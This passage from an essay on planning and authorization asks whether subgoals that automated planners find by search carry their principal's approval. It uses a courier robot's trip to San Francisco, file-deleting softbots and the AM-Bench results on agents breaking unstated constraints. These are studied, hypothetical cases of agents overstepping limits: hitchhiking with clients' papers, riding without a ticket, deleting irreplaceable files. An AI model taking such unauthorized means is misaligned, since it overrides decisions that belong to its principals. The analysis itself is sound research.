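For each phase, the planner may work down to the authorized level. It then stops and keeps a list of the remaining work until it is authorized to go further. The task assigner grants authority to execute separately, phase by phase.

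Tate illustrates this with the evacuation of civilians from Pacifica, a fictional island. The main phases are to mobilize, deploy, employ and terminate, while a further phase sustains the operation. The plan has six levels:

1. Select the type of mission.
2. Identify specific threats and locations.
3. Select the operations, forces and destinations.
4. Add the deployment of all units.
5. Add locations and calculate how long the main movements take.
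6. Add further movements by air and sea.

A plan down to level 3 is a concept plan, and one down to level 6 is a detailed plan. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorized such missions through a series of orders to the responsible commander. Tate summarizes the authority that each order gives, in simplified form:

| Order | Authority to plan | Authority to execute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning order | Concept plan | None |
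| Planning order | Detailed plan | None |
| Alert order | Detailed plan | Mobilization only |
| Execute order | Detailed plan | All phases |

The Joint Chiefs could skip some of the earlier orders. After a planning order, the commander may have a detailed plan for every phase but no authority to carry out any of it. Each step may come from a well-written schema, O-Plan's term for a description of an action and how to break it down. The alert order then authorizes the mobilization steps without any change to the schemas.

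Planning itself also needs authority in this scheme. Tate notes that even knowing somebody has decided to prepare a plan can affect a crisis. Similarly, if a law firm's robot asks a bus company about fares to a town where the firm is secretly negotiating, the question could hint at the negotiations.

The clerk could control the courier robot in the same way. The clerk might first let it plan only as far as choosing between the bus and the train, then let it work out the details, and finally let it buy a ticket but not board. Tate allows any component of a plan to count as a phase, so the clerk could in principle authorize Buyticket(bus) on its own.

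Tate did give schemas some role in managing authority. Edinburgh was revising its language for writing them, and in the new model an activity's inputs and outputs could include authority as well as conditions and resources. A schema for spending the firm's money could therefore list authority as an input, and another activity, such as asking the clerk, could provide it. But the task assigner would change authority by communicating with the planner, and Tate did not envisage any form in the schema language for making such changes.

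Most of this had not yet been implemented. In 1993, the task assigner used a simple menu to tell the other agents when they could create a plan and when they could execute one. *An Engineer's Approach to the Application of Knowledge Based Planning and Scheduling* (Tate, Drabble and Dalton, 1995) reported that the current release of O-Plan had a simple authority scheme and displayed its status at the top of the menu. In the paper's example, O-Plan has authority to plan every phase of an operation on Pacifica in unlimited detail, but no authority to execute any of it.

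Tate and colleagues had also connected a prototype graphical interface for assigning tasks. They said they still intended to add more comprehensive support, with separate authority for each phase and level. In *O-Plan* (1996), Tate, Drabble and Dalton wrote that the menu supported managing authority to plan and execute, and they listed authority requirements among the constraints that a plan can contain.

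The 1995 report also contains an idea more favorable to premise 3. It treats each schema as belonging to a "manager", who directs its steps and uses their own resources. The manager takes care of some conditions personally and relies on others for the rest. For the bus trip, the manager would make sure the robot has a ticket but would rely on the bus company to run the bus. If a real person at the law firm had this role and wrote the bus schema, that person might well be entitled to approve the purchase.

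Usually, though, the manager is only a way of thinking about the schema. The same report says the domain writer takes responsibility for deliberately narrowing the search, but this responsibility is technical and gives the writer no authority over the mission.

Schemas still affect what an authorization covers. If the clerk authorizes the whole trip and the robot goes by bus, the schema determines which steps that involves. But O-Plan does not get all its steps by breaking down larger ones. Tate explains that a planner can also look for an activity whose effect is required by some condition, much as in means-ends search. The proposal does not make authority depend on which method the planner used, so an order to execute the mobilization phase would apply to both kinds of steps.

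## Whether subgoals found by search lack authorization

An order to execute a phase in O-Plan would also cover steps that the planner had found by search. This counts against premise 4, which holds that subgoals found by search have no approval comparable to an author's. A more general objection is that assigning any task gives this kind of approval. If the law firm tells its robot to be in San Francisco, it has presumably authorized whatever the robot needs to do to get there.

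### From the end to the means

James Madison stated the objection as an axiom in Federalist No. 44, an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, which University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 18* reprints: "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised". Immanuel Kant held a related view about individuals. Lee (2010), in *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative*, puts Kant's principle in logical form, roughly as follows. If reason has decisive influence on a person *A*, then for every end *E* that *A* wills and every means *M*,

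if *M* is indispensably necessary to *E* and in *A*'s power, then *A* wills *M*.

Kant's principle concerns what one person wills, and a principal's unexpressed will authorizes nothing. The law of implied authority, which covers acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, fills this gap. Together they give the following case against premise 4:

1. The firm wills that the robot be in San Francisco.
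2. A rational principal who wills an end also wills the means that are indispensable to it.
3. By assigning the task, the firm makes the first fact known to the robot, and a reasonable agent would infer the second.
4. The robot therefore has the firm's approval for every indispensable means, whether a programmer wrote it into a method or a search found it.

If this is right, means-ends search is a way of working out what the principal has already approved.

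### Testing the argument on three means

The argument works for leaving Phoenix. Every plan for the trip makes At(Phx) false, so the firm cannot sensibly ask for the robot to be in San Francisco and then object that it left Phoenix. Nobody has to write this subgoal into a method to authorize it.

Very little else is indispensable, though. The robot can go by bus, by train or by hitchhiking, and these plans share only the departure and the arrival. Boarding the bus becomes necessary only after the planner has picked Getout(bus, SF) as the way to achieve At(SF). The subgoals that follow from that choice are necessary for the plan but not for reaching SF. Any authority the robot has to board the bus therefore depends on its authority to go by bus.

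A planner can also be wrong about which subgoals are indispensable. If the designer had written operators only for the bus, every plan the search could find would include boarding one, but that omission would not change what the firm wants. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar consider such gaps inevitable in any model of a complex setting, whether people wrote it or a machine learned it.

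The bus is one of several sufficient means, so Kant's principle implies only that the firm wills some way of getting to San Francisco. Implied authority goes further, because an agent may normally use the usual means, and both the bus and the train are usual. But the robot's authority then comes from custom. Hitchhiking would get it to San Francisco just as surely, but isn't customary for a courier carrying clients' papers.

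The hardest case is a means that the principal would refuse. Suppose the robot has no money and can get there only by hitchhiking. A firm that learns this can rationally either accept hitchhiking or give up the trip. Kant's principle seems to imply that the firm wills hitchhiking, because it is now indispensable and in the robot's power, but the principle only rules out keeping the end while rejecting its only means. If the robot hitchhikes, it decides for the firm whether to give up the trip. The answer might be different if the firm had said that the papers must arrive whatever it takes, since the end would then be *required*, as in Madison's axiom.

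So if implied authority counts, premise 4 is false for many ordinary subgoals. But an assigned goal does not authorize every means a search can find.

### Ross's paradox and free-choice permission

Two old puzzles in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, help explain why authority to pursue a goal doesn't automatically extend to each way of reaching it. One is Alf Ross's paradox. Lindström (2007), in *Ross' paradox*, derives it from the standard principle that if a person ought to do *a*, and anyone who does *a* necessarily does *b*, the person ought to do *b*. Someone who has promised to post a letter ought to post it. Anyone who posts a letter necessarily posts it or burns it, so by this principle the person ought to post the letter or burn it.

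In *Alf Ross' paradox*, Persson discusses a second principle that makes the result worse. Under this principle, if you ought to do *a* or *b* and you do not do *a*, you ought to do *b*, so somebody who fails to post the letter ought to burn it. Persson responds that the logic creates a paradox out of something people can easily say in ordinary language without one. Logicians have tried restricting the first principle, but Hansen argues in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that this does not solve the problem.

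A planner's goal resembles the conclusion "post it or burn it". The firm wants the robot to take the papers to San Francisco by some ordinary means of transport. It follows that the firm wants At(SF), so the clerk enters that as the goal. Hitchhiking would achieve At(SF) but not what the firm wanted, just as burning the letter satisfies "post it or burn it" but doesn't keep the promise to post it.

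The other puzzle is *free-choice permission*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* groups with Ross's paradox as a problem about the same rule. If the clerk says, "You may take the bus or the train," the robot may take either. This suggests a general principle that permission for *a* or *b* gives permission for *a* and permission for *b*. Writing P for "it is permitted that", one can then argue:

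1. The clerk permits the bus, so P(bus).
2. Taking the bus entails taking the bus or hitchhiking, so P(bus ∨ hitchhike).
3. By the free-choice principle, P(hitchhike).

Any permission would imply every other permission. Standard systems avoid this by keeping step 2 and rejecting step 3, since in these systems P(bus ∨ hitchhike) means only that at least one of the two is permitted.

The free-choice principle would permit too much if applied to goals. Arriving in San Francisco is logically equivalent to either arriving after stealing a passenger's luggage or arriving without stealing any. If permission to arrive were a free choice among all the ways of arriving, it would include permission for the theft.

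The clerk's sentence gives a real choice because the clerk selected and offered both options. When a planner expands At(SF) into the bus, the train and hitchhiking, the alternatives come from the operators, and nobody has offered them. This difference is the best point in favor of premise 4. Like the clerk's sentence, the two methods for Travel list specific options, but they amount to an offer only if somebody entitled to make one wrote or adopted them. This advantage of methods therefore depends on premises 1 and 3.

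### The agent that frees disk space

Weld and Etzioni gave an example of a search that finds a means the user would refuse. A user tells a softbot, or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without first copying them to tape. Weld and Etzioni also imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller, some tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

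One remedy would be to give the agent a utility function that ranks all the states of the world, but the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. Weld and Etzioni wanted a planner that would accept any plan that reached the goal and satisfied a few constraints. The dont-disturb constraint, applied earlier to the bus ticket, has the following formal definition. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the *j*th action. A sequence of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every way θ of replacing the variables in *C* with objects,

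if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then Wⱼ ⊨ *C*θ.

For the files, the constraint is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)).

Anything on tape or on the disk at the start must remain in at least one of those places. The agent does not have to repair existing violations. For example, if a constraint forbids anyone else to read Gore's files and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave it readable. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint, so constraints can never contradict one another.

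Suppose the planner considers removing paper.tex, which exists only on the disk. The removal makes isa(paper.tex, file) false, so it violates the constraint if written.to.tape(paper.tex) is false too. As with the ticket, the planner has four possible repairs:

| Repair | Removing paper.tex |
|---|---|
| Disavow the effect as already true at the start | Impossible, because the file exists |
| Confront it by making its condition false | Impossible, because removal always deletes the file |
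| Evade it by making another part of the constraint true | Possible, by archiving the file first |
| Refuse to add the action | Possible, by looking for another way to free space |

The planner could use confrontation if a cleanup command deleted paper.tex only when the file was in a temporary folder. It could move the file elsewhere and then run the command.

If the planner evades the threat, written.to.tape(paper.tex) becomes a new subgoal, and the finished plan archives the file and then removes it. The user asked only for disk space, and the constraint only prohibited a kind of loss. Nobody wrote that the agent should archive anything. The user would still probably much prefer this subgoal to the original plan to delete the file, although both came from the same search.

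Archiving the file is authorized only if the original task covers it, as an incidental step that a reasonable user would expect. Whoever wrote the constraint evidently thought about tape, because the constraint treats deletion as harmless when a copy is on tape. But a constraint that forbids some deletions does not permit the agent to use the tape. If the tape belongs to another department, or people without access to the file can read the tape, the agent may need permission that it doesn't have. The planner would check for this only if somebody had written another constraint.

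### Cleaning up, and what the constraints leave out

Some conditions matter only at the end. For these, Weld and Etzioni defined a weaker constraint, restore(*C*). With *G* as the goal and Wₙ as the final state, a plan satisfies it if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then Wₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ.

For example, restore(compressed(*f*)) lets the agent uncompress old mail files to look for a message if it compresses them again afterwards. The second alternative in the formula makes an exception when the user's goal itself requires a file to be uncompressed. Dont-disturb constraints therefore take priority over the goal, which takes priority over restore constraints.

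The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds a cleanup subgoal for each mess the plan makes. Cleaning can itself make a mess, as when somebody wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner checks the new actions as well. If it can't achieve a cleanup subgoal, it drops that one and continues with the next. The result may be untidier than necessary, because the first phase might choose an action whose mess nobody can clean up when another action would have achieved the goal without any mess.

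Weld and Etzioni called their paper "a call to arms" and did not claim that they had found the right way to formalize harm. They listed several limits:

- The agent has complete and correct information, nothing else changes the world, and every action has a predictable result. They considered weakening these assumptions the most important open problem.
- Some tasks legitimately use up resources. A constraint to use as little as possible might require the planner to compare every plan.
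- The planner cannot trade a small harm against a large benefit without the expensive methods of decision theory.
- An agent could also prevent people from harming themselves, but it does not know what they are trying to do. It might tidy up while somebody is still working, or neglect useful work to look for dangers.

Rejecting harmful actions can also make the planner search much longer, or even forever. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) later addressed part of this problem. It studied a condition that must stay false throughout a plan. Its planner learns from its search which states unavoidably lead to that condition and abandons them early.

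### Limiting changes that nobody requested

All these constraints require somebody to name the harm in advance. A planner could instead treat every change outside the goal as potentially harmful. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change resulting from a plan that the goal does not explicitly prescribe. One of the paper's methods looks for a plan that changes the truth value of as few statements outside the goal as possible. After reaching the goal, the planner checks each of these statements and adds a penalty of 1 if its truth value has changed, so the plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects.

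For the trip to San Francisco, this method would reject the plan that the firm would most likely approve and accept the two that Kambhampati and colleagues called unacceptable. Buying a ticket and taking the bus has two side effects, because the robot is no longer in Phoenix and it also ends up with a ticket. Hitchhiking and riding without a ticket each have only the first.

Klassen and colleagues recognized that counting changes does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so they proposed looking at what a plan prevents other agents from doing. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot cross the oiled squares, but the truck can clean up to three of them. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain.

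| What the planner minimized | Statements changed | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary planning | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Changed statements | 13 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Blocked goals | not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

To minimize blocked goals, the planner reaches its own goal, copies the resulting state and searches for a way for each animal to reach its goal from there. It incurs a penalty for each goal left unachieved. Minimizing the number of changed statements made the truck's plan cleaner but didn't help the animals.

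Somebody still has to list the other agents' goals, and Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting those goals could block goals that nobody listed. The method also considers only what other agents can do immediately after the plan ends, not while the robot is acting.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022), a related position paper, explains why the problem may grow. People have often written a planning model and its goal together, so the goal mentions whatever matters in the model. If a program learns the model from data, the person who writes the goal may not know which statements the model contains. An untrained user may also expect the planner to fill in an incomplete goal with common sense, as another person would. But a learned model may have a large vocabulary, which can let a planner detect effects that its user never considered.

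Some side effects change only what people believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, simulated a kitchen where a robot cooks with items from two cupboards and a person later needs some of them. A robot that considered only its own task put everything in the nearer cupboard. The person then needed 7 extra points of effort to get the dishes, and a person who checked only one cupboard never found them. A robot that considered the person's likely beliefs used 4 points of its own effort to put everything back in its original place.

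These methods can make unauthorized harm less likely, but they do not determine what anyone has authorized. The firm may welcome a change that it did not specify in its goal, or object to a plan, such as hitchhiking, that changes almost nothing.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, test whether a whole plan is morally permissible. They assign each action and fact a number, which is negative if the action or fact is morally bad, and apply several ethical principles to the plan. The principle most relevant here allows harm as a side effect but forbids it as a means to the goal.

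To decide whether a harmful effect is a means or a side effect, they ask what would have happened without it. A fact *m* is a means to a goal fact *e* if the plan achieves *e*, but would no longer do so if *m* were deleted from the effects of some subset of the plan's actions. They illustrate this with two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. If that person survived, the five would still be safe, so the death is a side effect. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. If he did not end up on the track, the five would die, so his death is a means.

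The definition refers to subsets because two actions can have the same effect. If a lamp and a candle both light a room, deleting either effect alone leaves the room bright, which would suggest that light is not a means to seeing anything, so the test has to delete both. A plan with many actions has a huge number of subsets, and Lindner and colleagues prove that the test is co-NP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that a particular subset shows the harm to be a means, but no known method can quickly rule out every subset in all cases.

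The test is also one of five conditions in their version of the *doctrine of double effect*. The other four are that no action in the plan is bad in itself, that the goal includes something good, that the goal includes nothing bad, and that the final state is good on balance. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) cites an experiment in which many participants from different backgrounds responded to moral dilemmas with choices that conformed to the doctrine.

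Means-ends search adopts a subgoal because a later step depends on it, so a harmful subgoal will usually count as a means. But the result can depend on how the designer describes an action. Suppose the loss of paper.tex is morally bad, and consider two descriptions of removing it:

- Removal has two direct effects: the file disappears, and disk use falls below 90%. If one deletes the first effect, disk use still falls, so the loss is a side effect and the plan passes.
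- Removal has one effect, that the file disappears, and disk use then falls automatically because the file is gone. If one deletes the first effect, disk use stays high, so the loss is a means and the plan fails.

Both describe the same computer. Lindner and colleagues also define a do-no-harm principle, which forbids a bad outcome if the agent could have avoided it by leaving out some of its actions. The plan violates this principle under either description.

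Unlike dont-disturb, the do-no-harm principle judges only the final state. Deleting paper.tex would violate dont-disturb as soon as the file disappeared, even if the agent later recovered it from another computer. But dont-disturb permits an agent to fix a problem that existed at the start and then cause it again, which do-no-harm forbids.

Researchers have also tried to build such principles into planning itself and to explain the verdicts. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) evaluated several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle, instead of only checking finished plans. In an example from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), the explanation for rejecting a plan is simply that lying is bad.

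Moral permissibility is different from authorization. Suppose hitchhiking exposes the clients' papers to a stranger, and the designer marks this exposure as bad. The robot would arrive even without the exposure, so the exposure is only a side effect. The rule against harmful means therefore permits hitchhiking, although the firm would refuse it. Conversely, the firm could instruct the robot to lie to a bus driver about its luggage, which would authorize something that a moral test might forbid.

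### Cases that nobody foresaw

Principals often leave their limits unstated, and recent experiments with language-model agents show how little a goal conveys about those limits. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with unclear or missing information. When the constraints were unclear or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that complied with the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the evaluation included restrictions that nobody had told the agents about. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions could have rescued unfinished work but would have left most of the violations in place.

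A principal can state the limits by listing what is forbidden or by listing which procedures are permitted. The two lists may agree on every case the principal considered, but they treat other cases differently.

| Unforeseen case | The planner has only a list of prohibitions | The planner has only a list of procedures |
|---|---|---|
| A free shuttle starts running to San Francisco | It can use the shuttle | It ignores the shuttle |
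| A freight company starts accepting robots as parcels | It can ship the robot with the papers inside | It ignores the freight company |
| Somebody saves the only copy of a thesis in a folder that a procedure empties | It protects the thesis if a general rule covers the loss | It deletes the thesis |

The first two rows assume that the planner has operators for the new services. In these rows, the list of procedures excludes one option that would be good for the firm and one that would be bad. The firm didn't decide on either exclusion. The prohibitions leave the robot with a weak permission to use both services, and the methods don't mention them.

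The third row is less favorable to authored procedures. The procedure's author approved emptying the folder assuming it held nothing valuable, and a planner that only follows methods does not recheck that assumption. Weld and Etzioni's file constraint would protect the thesis without mentioning it, because the constraint applies to every file. Like a general permission, a general prohibition can cover cases its author never imagined.

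Madison thought that listing every power the government needed would have required "a complete digest of laws". A partial list of forbidden powers would name the least necessary and least proper ones, and he thought the improper powers left out would then seem less firmly excluded than if there had been no list. For example, if the firm bans hitchhiking and riding without a ticket, somebody could take the omission of freight as consent. Madison preferred to rely on the general principle about ends and means. A human courier can similarly ask what a law firm would normally accept, but a planner can apply that standard only if somebody has put it into a form that the program can check.

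The firm may also discover a mistake later with a list of prohibitions than with a list of procedures. With procedures, the robot may still be in Phoenix when the clerk learns about the shuttle, but with prohibitions, the firm may not hear about the freight company until its clients' papers are already in a container.

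## Planners that search when the library runs out

Some planners use authored methods where they exist and search the operators elsewhere, so a single plan can contain subgoals from both sources. Suppose the courier robot has no cash, but its designer has written an operator, Withdraw, for getting some from a cash machine. The bus method needs money and no method covers getting it, so a hybrid planner finds Withdraw by search. The plan is Withdraw, Getin, Buyticket, Getout. If only authored subgoals were authorized, the robot would be authorized to buy the ticket but not to withdraw the money for it.

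Hybrid planners differ in what makes them search, in what the search may add, and in whether the library still excludes anything afterwards.

### Marking where the methods are complete

Kambhampati and colleagues built their 1998 planner for domains where people have written methods for only some activities. Like the partial-order planner described earlier, it takes an open precondition and adds a step that achieves it, but the step may also be a compound task, which the planner later breaks down with a method. Search therefore begins with the first open precondition rather than after the methods fail, and two rules limit what the planner may add.

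A compound task dominates an action if one of the task's decompositions contains that action. Under the rule of *maximal abstraction*, a planner that needs a condition *c* may not add an action if a compound task that dominates that action also achieves *c*.

The other rule depends on a mark, hierarchicalized(*c*), which the designer can add to the domain to assert that every desirable plan for *c* fits a compound task that has *c* among its primary effects. If *c* has the mark and some compound task achieves *c*, the planner ignores ordinary actions for *c*. If *c* has no mark, the planner may add an ordinary action that no compound task dominates, although Kambhampati and colleagues recommend trying the compound tasks first.

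Six actions can achieve At(SF), and the rules sort them as follows.

| Action | What dominates it | May the planner add it without the mark? | And with the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel(Phx, SF) | nothing | yes, preferably first | yes |
| Gobybus(Phx, SF), Gobytrain(Phx, SF) | Travel | no | no |
| Getout(bus, SF), Getout(train, SF) | Travel, and Gobybus or Gobytrain | no | no |
| Hitchhike(Phx, SF) | nothing | yes | no |

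A robot with money will normally take the bus or the train whether or not the mark is there. A robot that has no money and no means of getting any will hitchhike if the mark is missing, and will get no plan if it is there. Neither robot will ride the bus without a ticket, because the planner can add Getout(bus, SF) only by breaking down Gobybus, which also adds the ticket purchase.

The rule of maximal abstraction keeps the ticket in the plan. DPOCL, an earlier hybrid planner, considered compound tasks alongside the actions inside them. Kambhampati and colleagues objected that this makes the planner search some plans twice and can violate user intent. For the trip, such a planner could choose Getout(bus, SF) directly and leave out the ticket.

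Each mark covers one condition. If the designer marks At(SF) but not Have(money), the planner can't hitchhike, but it can use any operator that yields money, which might be Withdraw or an operator for borrowing from strangers. So buying the ticket, an authored step, can start a search that the library doesn't limit.

The mark also gives meaning to a missing method. Kambhampati and colleagues compare it to declaring that a database is complete on one topic, so that a missing entry on that topic counts as false. Their hybrid approach is meant to let designers add methods and marks as they gain experience. A designer who adds the mark and leaves out hitchhiking has said that it is not a desirable way to reach San Francisco. Whether that binds the robot on the law firm's behalf still depends on the designer's standing.

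They also point out that ordinary HTN planners can represent the same domains if, for every action that nothing dominates, one adds a compound task whose only method consists of that action. A program could add these tasks automatically. Hitchhike would then come from a method, say one for a task called Gobythumb, although nobody had made any new decision about hitchhiking. I find this hard to reconcile with the idea that appearing in a method authorizes a subgoal.

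### Inserting actions that no method contains

*HTN planning with task insertion* is a looser combination. Geier and Bercher gave it a simplified formal definition in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*. The planner breaks down the initial task with methods as usual, but it may also insert any number of actions that the methods don't mention, such as the trip to the cash machine, even if nothing has failed. Alford, Bercher and Aha, in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, see a practical benefit in this, because a designer can specify only part of the hierarchy and leave the planner to insert whatever is missing.

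Insertion can add actions but never remove them. A plan for Travel(Phx, SF) must still contain all three actions of the bus method or all three of the train method, so hitchhiking alone is not a solution. But if the robot also had an operator for hitchhiking back to Phoenix, it could hitchhike to San Francisco, hitchhike back and then take the bus.

The restriction can disappear if a task has a method without steps. A designer might reasonably write such a method for Travel, to cover the case where the robot is already in San Francisco. With task insertion, the planner could insert Hitchhike before the step that checks this condition. The check would succeed, and the plan would count as a proper decomposition of Travel.

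Höller and colleagues proved that task insertion takes away some of the power to exclude plans. Their example is the set of plans that repeat one action a multiple of three times. Suppose the firm wants its robot to ring the office bell three times, or six, or nine. Two ordinary HTN methods are enough:

```
Ringbell  →  Ring, Ring, Ring, Ringbell
Ringbell  →  Ring, Ring, Ring
```

With task insertion, no set of methods can express this. Put in terms of the bell, the proof goes like this:

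1. Suppose some problem with task insertion allowed exactly the multiples of three. Ringing three times would then be a plan.
2. As in the earlier proof about STRIPS, the state stops changing after the first ring. A fourth ring is therefore possible, and the goal still holds after it.
3. The planner may insert a fourth ring, because it may insert any action.
4. Ringing four times is therefore also a plan, which contradicts the assumption.

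The designer can still require *at least* three rings, which STRIPS cannot do. Preconditions can also stop a planner from inserting actions into a method. In the three partners' example, each signing can delete a statement that it requires, so nobody can sign twice. The planner then has nothing left to insert, and five methods exclude the order *abc*, as in ordinary HTN planning.

In return, the planner can always determine whether a plan exists, which is impossible for HTN planning in general. A related result is that these sets of plans are always regular because, as Höller and colleagues explain, the planner can stop a recursion at the first opportunity and insert the missing parts. Xiao (2017) added state constraints in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* and found that they made the problem no harder. The extended formalism also covers a relaxed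 version of planning with goal networks.

### Methods that achieve goals instead of tasks

A *goal network* is a partially ordered set of goals. Its methods break a goal into subgoals rather than a task into subtasks. A method for taking the bus might break At(SF) into In(bus), Have(busticket) and At(SF), in that order.

Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, in *The GoDeL Planning System*, describe a planner that uses goal networks and keeps working when methods are missing. GoDeL picks a goal that has no unfinished goals before it, and then does the following:

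1. It collects the methods and actions that it can use in the current state and that are relevant to the goal. An action is relevant if it makes part of the goal true and no part of it false. A method is relevant if its last subgoal does so. GoDeL tries these one after another.
2. If they all fail, it computes *landmarks*, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for the goal. It adds those landmarks for which it has methods as new subgoals.
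3. If that fails too, it tries any action that is possible in the current state, relevant or not.

Landmarks are the indispensable means in Kant's principle, and a planner can compute them from the operators. The trip has no useful landmarks because its plans share only the departure and the arrival.

In one experiment, GoDeL had to deliver up to 60 packages within and between cities. The complete library had one method each for deliveries within a city, deliveries between cities and flights between airports. When Shivashankar and colleagues removed the method for deliveries between cities, GoDeL performed as well as before, because it inferred from landmarks the subgoals that the authored method would have supplied. When they also removed the method for flights, GoDeL had to find 66% of its plans by chaining actions together. The plans became nearly twice as long, and planning took almost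 ten times as long.

GoDeL's definition of a solution doesn't mention methods, so methods exclude nothing and only influence where the planner searches first. Hitchhike(Phx, SF) is possible in Phoenix and relevant to At(SF), so it is a candidate alongside the bus method from the beginning.

A later paper makes relevance part of the definition of a solution. In *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* (2016), Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues allow an action only if it is relevant to a goal that is currently open. They say this gives tighter control over solutions, as in HTN planning. The effect on the trip is rather odd:

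| Plan | Solution for GoDeL | Solution under the 2016 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus with a ticket | yes | yes |
| Take the bus without a ticket | yes | no |
| Hitchhike | yes | yes |
| Withdraw cash, then take the bus with a ticket | yes | no |

The robot can board a bus only after applying the bus method, which also makes the ticket a subgoal, because boarding doesn't itself make At(SF) true. Hitchhiking achieves At(SF) directly, so it needs no method. Withdrawing cash isn't relevant to any goal in the network, since the 2016 definition doesn't turn an action's preconditions into subgoals. A robot without cash could therefore hitchhike with its clients' papers but could not visit a cash machine on the way to the bus. The designer could allow the withdrawal by adding Have(money) to the bus method, but would have to change or remove the hitchhiking operator to exclude hitchhiking.

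### BDI agents that can plan

Lookahead in the BDI language CANPlan combines only authored plans, so it cannot go beyond the library. De Silva and colleagues argue that when an agent plans from first principles, for example because its authored plan for a task has failed, it should produce a *hybrid-plan*, which can contain compound tasks as well as actions. The agent can then still choose among the authored plans for each compound task, and try another if one fails.

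De Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that must send soil results from two locations. Planning yields four steps: drive to one location, do a soil experiment there, drive to the next and do another. In the library, each experiment ends with opening a connection to the lander, sending the results and closing the connection. Closing and reopening it between the experiments is unnecessary, so they prefer a plan that breaks the experiments into their parts and opens the connection only once. They assume an open connection uses almost no battery power. If the library's author had wanted the connection closed after every message for security, the improved plan would defeat that purpose.

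Their definition of redundancy causes a similar problem for the trip. A sequence of actions is non-redundant if one cannot delete any of them and still reach the goal. An *ideal* hybrid-plan must have a decomposition with this property. If the goal is At(SF), the robot still arrives without Buyticket(bus) in the bus plan, so neither Gobybus nor Travel can be an ideal hybrid-plan for this goal. The remaining plans are taking the bus without a ticket, taking the train without a ticket and hitchhiking.

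De Silva and colleagues want to respect user intent, and they note that plan libraries generally contain requirements beyond achieving a goal. The ticket is such a requirement, but the definition cannot distinguish it from needlessly reopening a connection. The designer would have to include the ticket in the goal or make it a precondition for getting out. De Silva and colleagues also prove that an ideal hybrid-plan exists whenever the operators alone can reach the goal, so the library never prevents the agent from finding one.

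*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* proposes a safeguard for agents of this kind. A planner would repair or replace actions in an existing plan, and a verification tool would then check that the patched plan still has the required safety properties. The check covers only the properties someone has stated, and paying the fare may not be among them.

### An ethical check for new plans

The closest match to the distinction between authored and searched subgoals comes from research on unmanned aircraft. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended the agent that controls such an aircraft so that it can compare plans and carry out the most ethical one. In slides about this work, Fisher explained that the agent calls planners in unexpected situations and then chooses among the options they offer. This suggests that in normal operation the agent runs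 its library plans unchanged and ranks plans ethically only when it needs a new one.

The group verified a prototype, showing that the agent behaves unethically only when it has no option that is more ethical. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) developed a general framework for this kind of plan selection and proved that their agent carries out the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". An agent that wrongly believes a field is empty may still choose to land there.

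Suppose the courier robot worked this way and had no money and no cash machine. No library plan would be available, so the planner might propose hitchhiking or riding without a ticket. If the ranking counts exposing clients' papers as worse than not paying a fare, the robot will ride without a ticket. That may be the more ethical choice, but the firm has approved neither. A rule for choosing the best available plan also can't make the robot stop and ask unless staying in Phoenix and calling the clerk is one of the options.

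This design seems to subject generated plans to a check that authored plans don't face. I think this is because people can review a library before the aircraft takes off but can't review a plan that doesn't exist yet. That is a good reason to check new plans more carefully even if authored plans carry no permission, so the design need not support premise 4. The reason is weaker if the library was reviewed badly or not at all, which may be true of the programmer's guess about how to take a bus.

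The check may also start too late, because a library plan can still apply in unforeseen circumstances. In the earlier example, the procedure for emptying a folder still applies when the folder contains the only copy of a thesis. An agent that consults its ethical ranking only after the library fails would delete the thesis without checking the ranking.

### Whether a repaired plan must follow from the methods

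Even when the methods cover a task, something can go wrong while the agent carries out its plan. An HTN planner can then repair the plan using only the library. This leaves open whether the methods must allow the whole sequence of actions, including those the agent has already performed.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) shows that three recent algorithms give different answers. Take the earlier case where the bus breaks down in Phoenix after the robot has bought its ticket.

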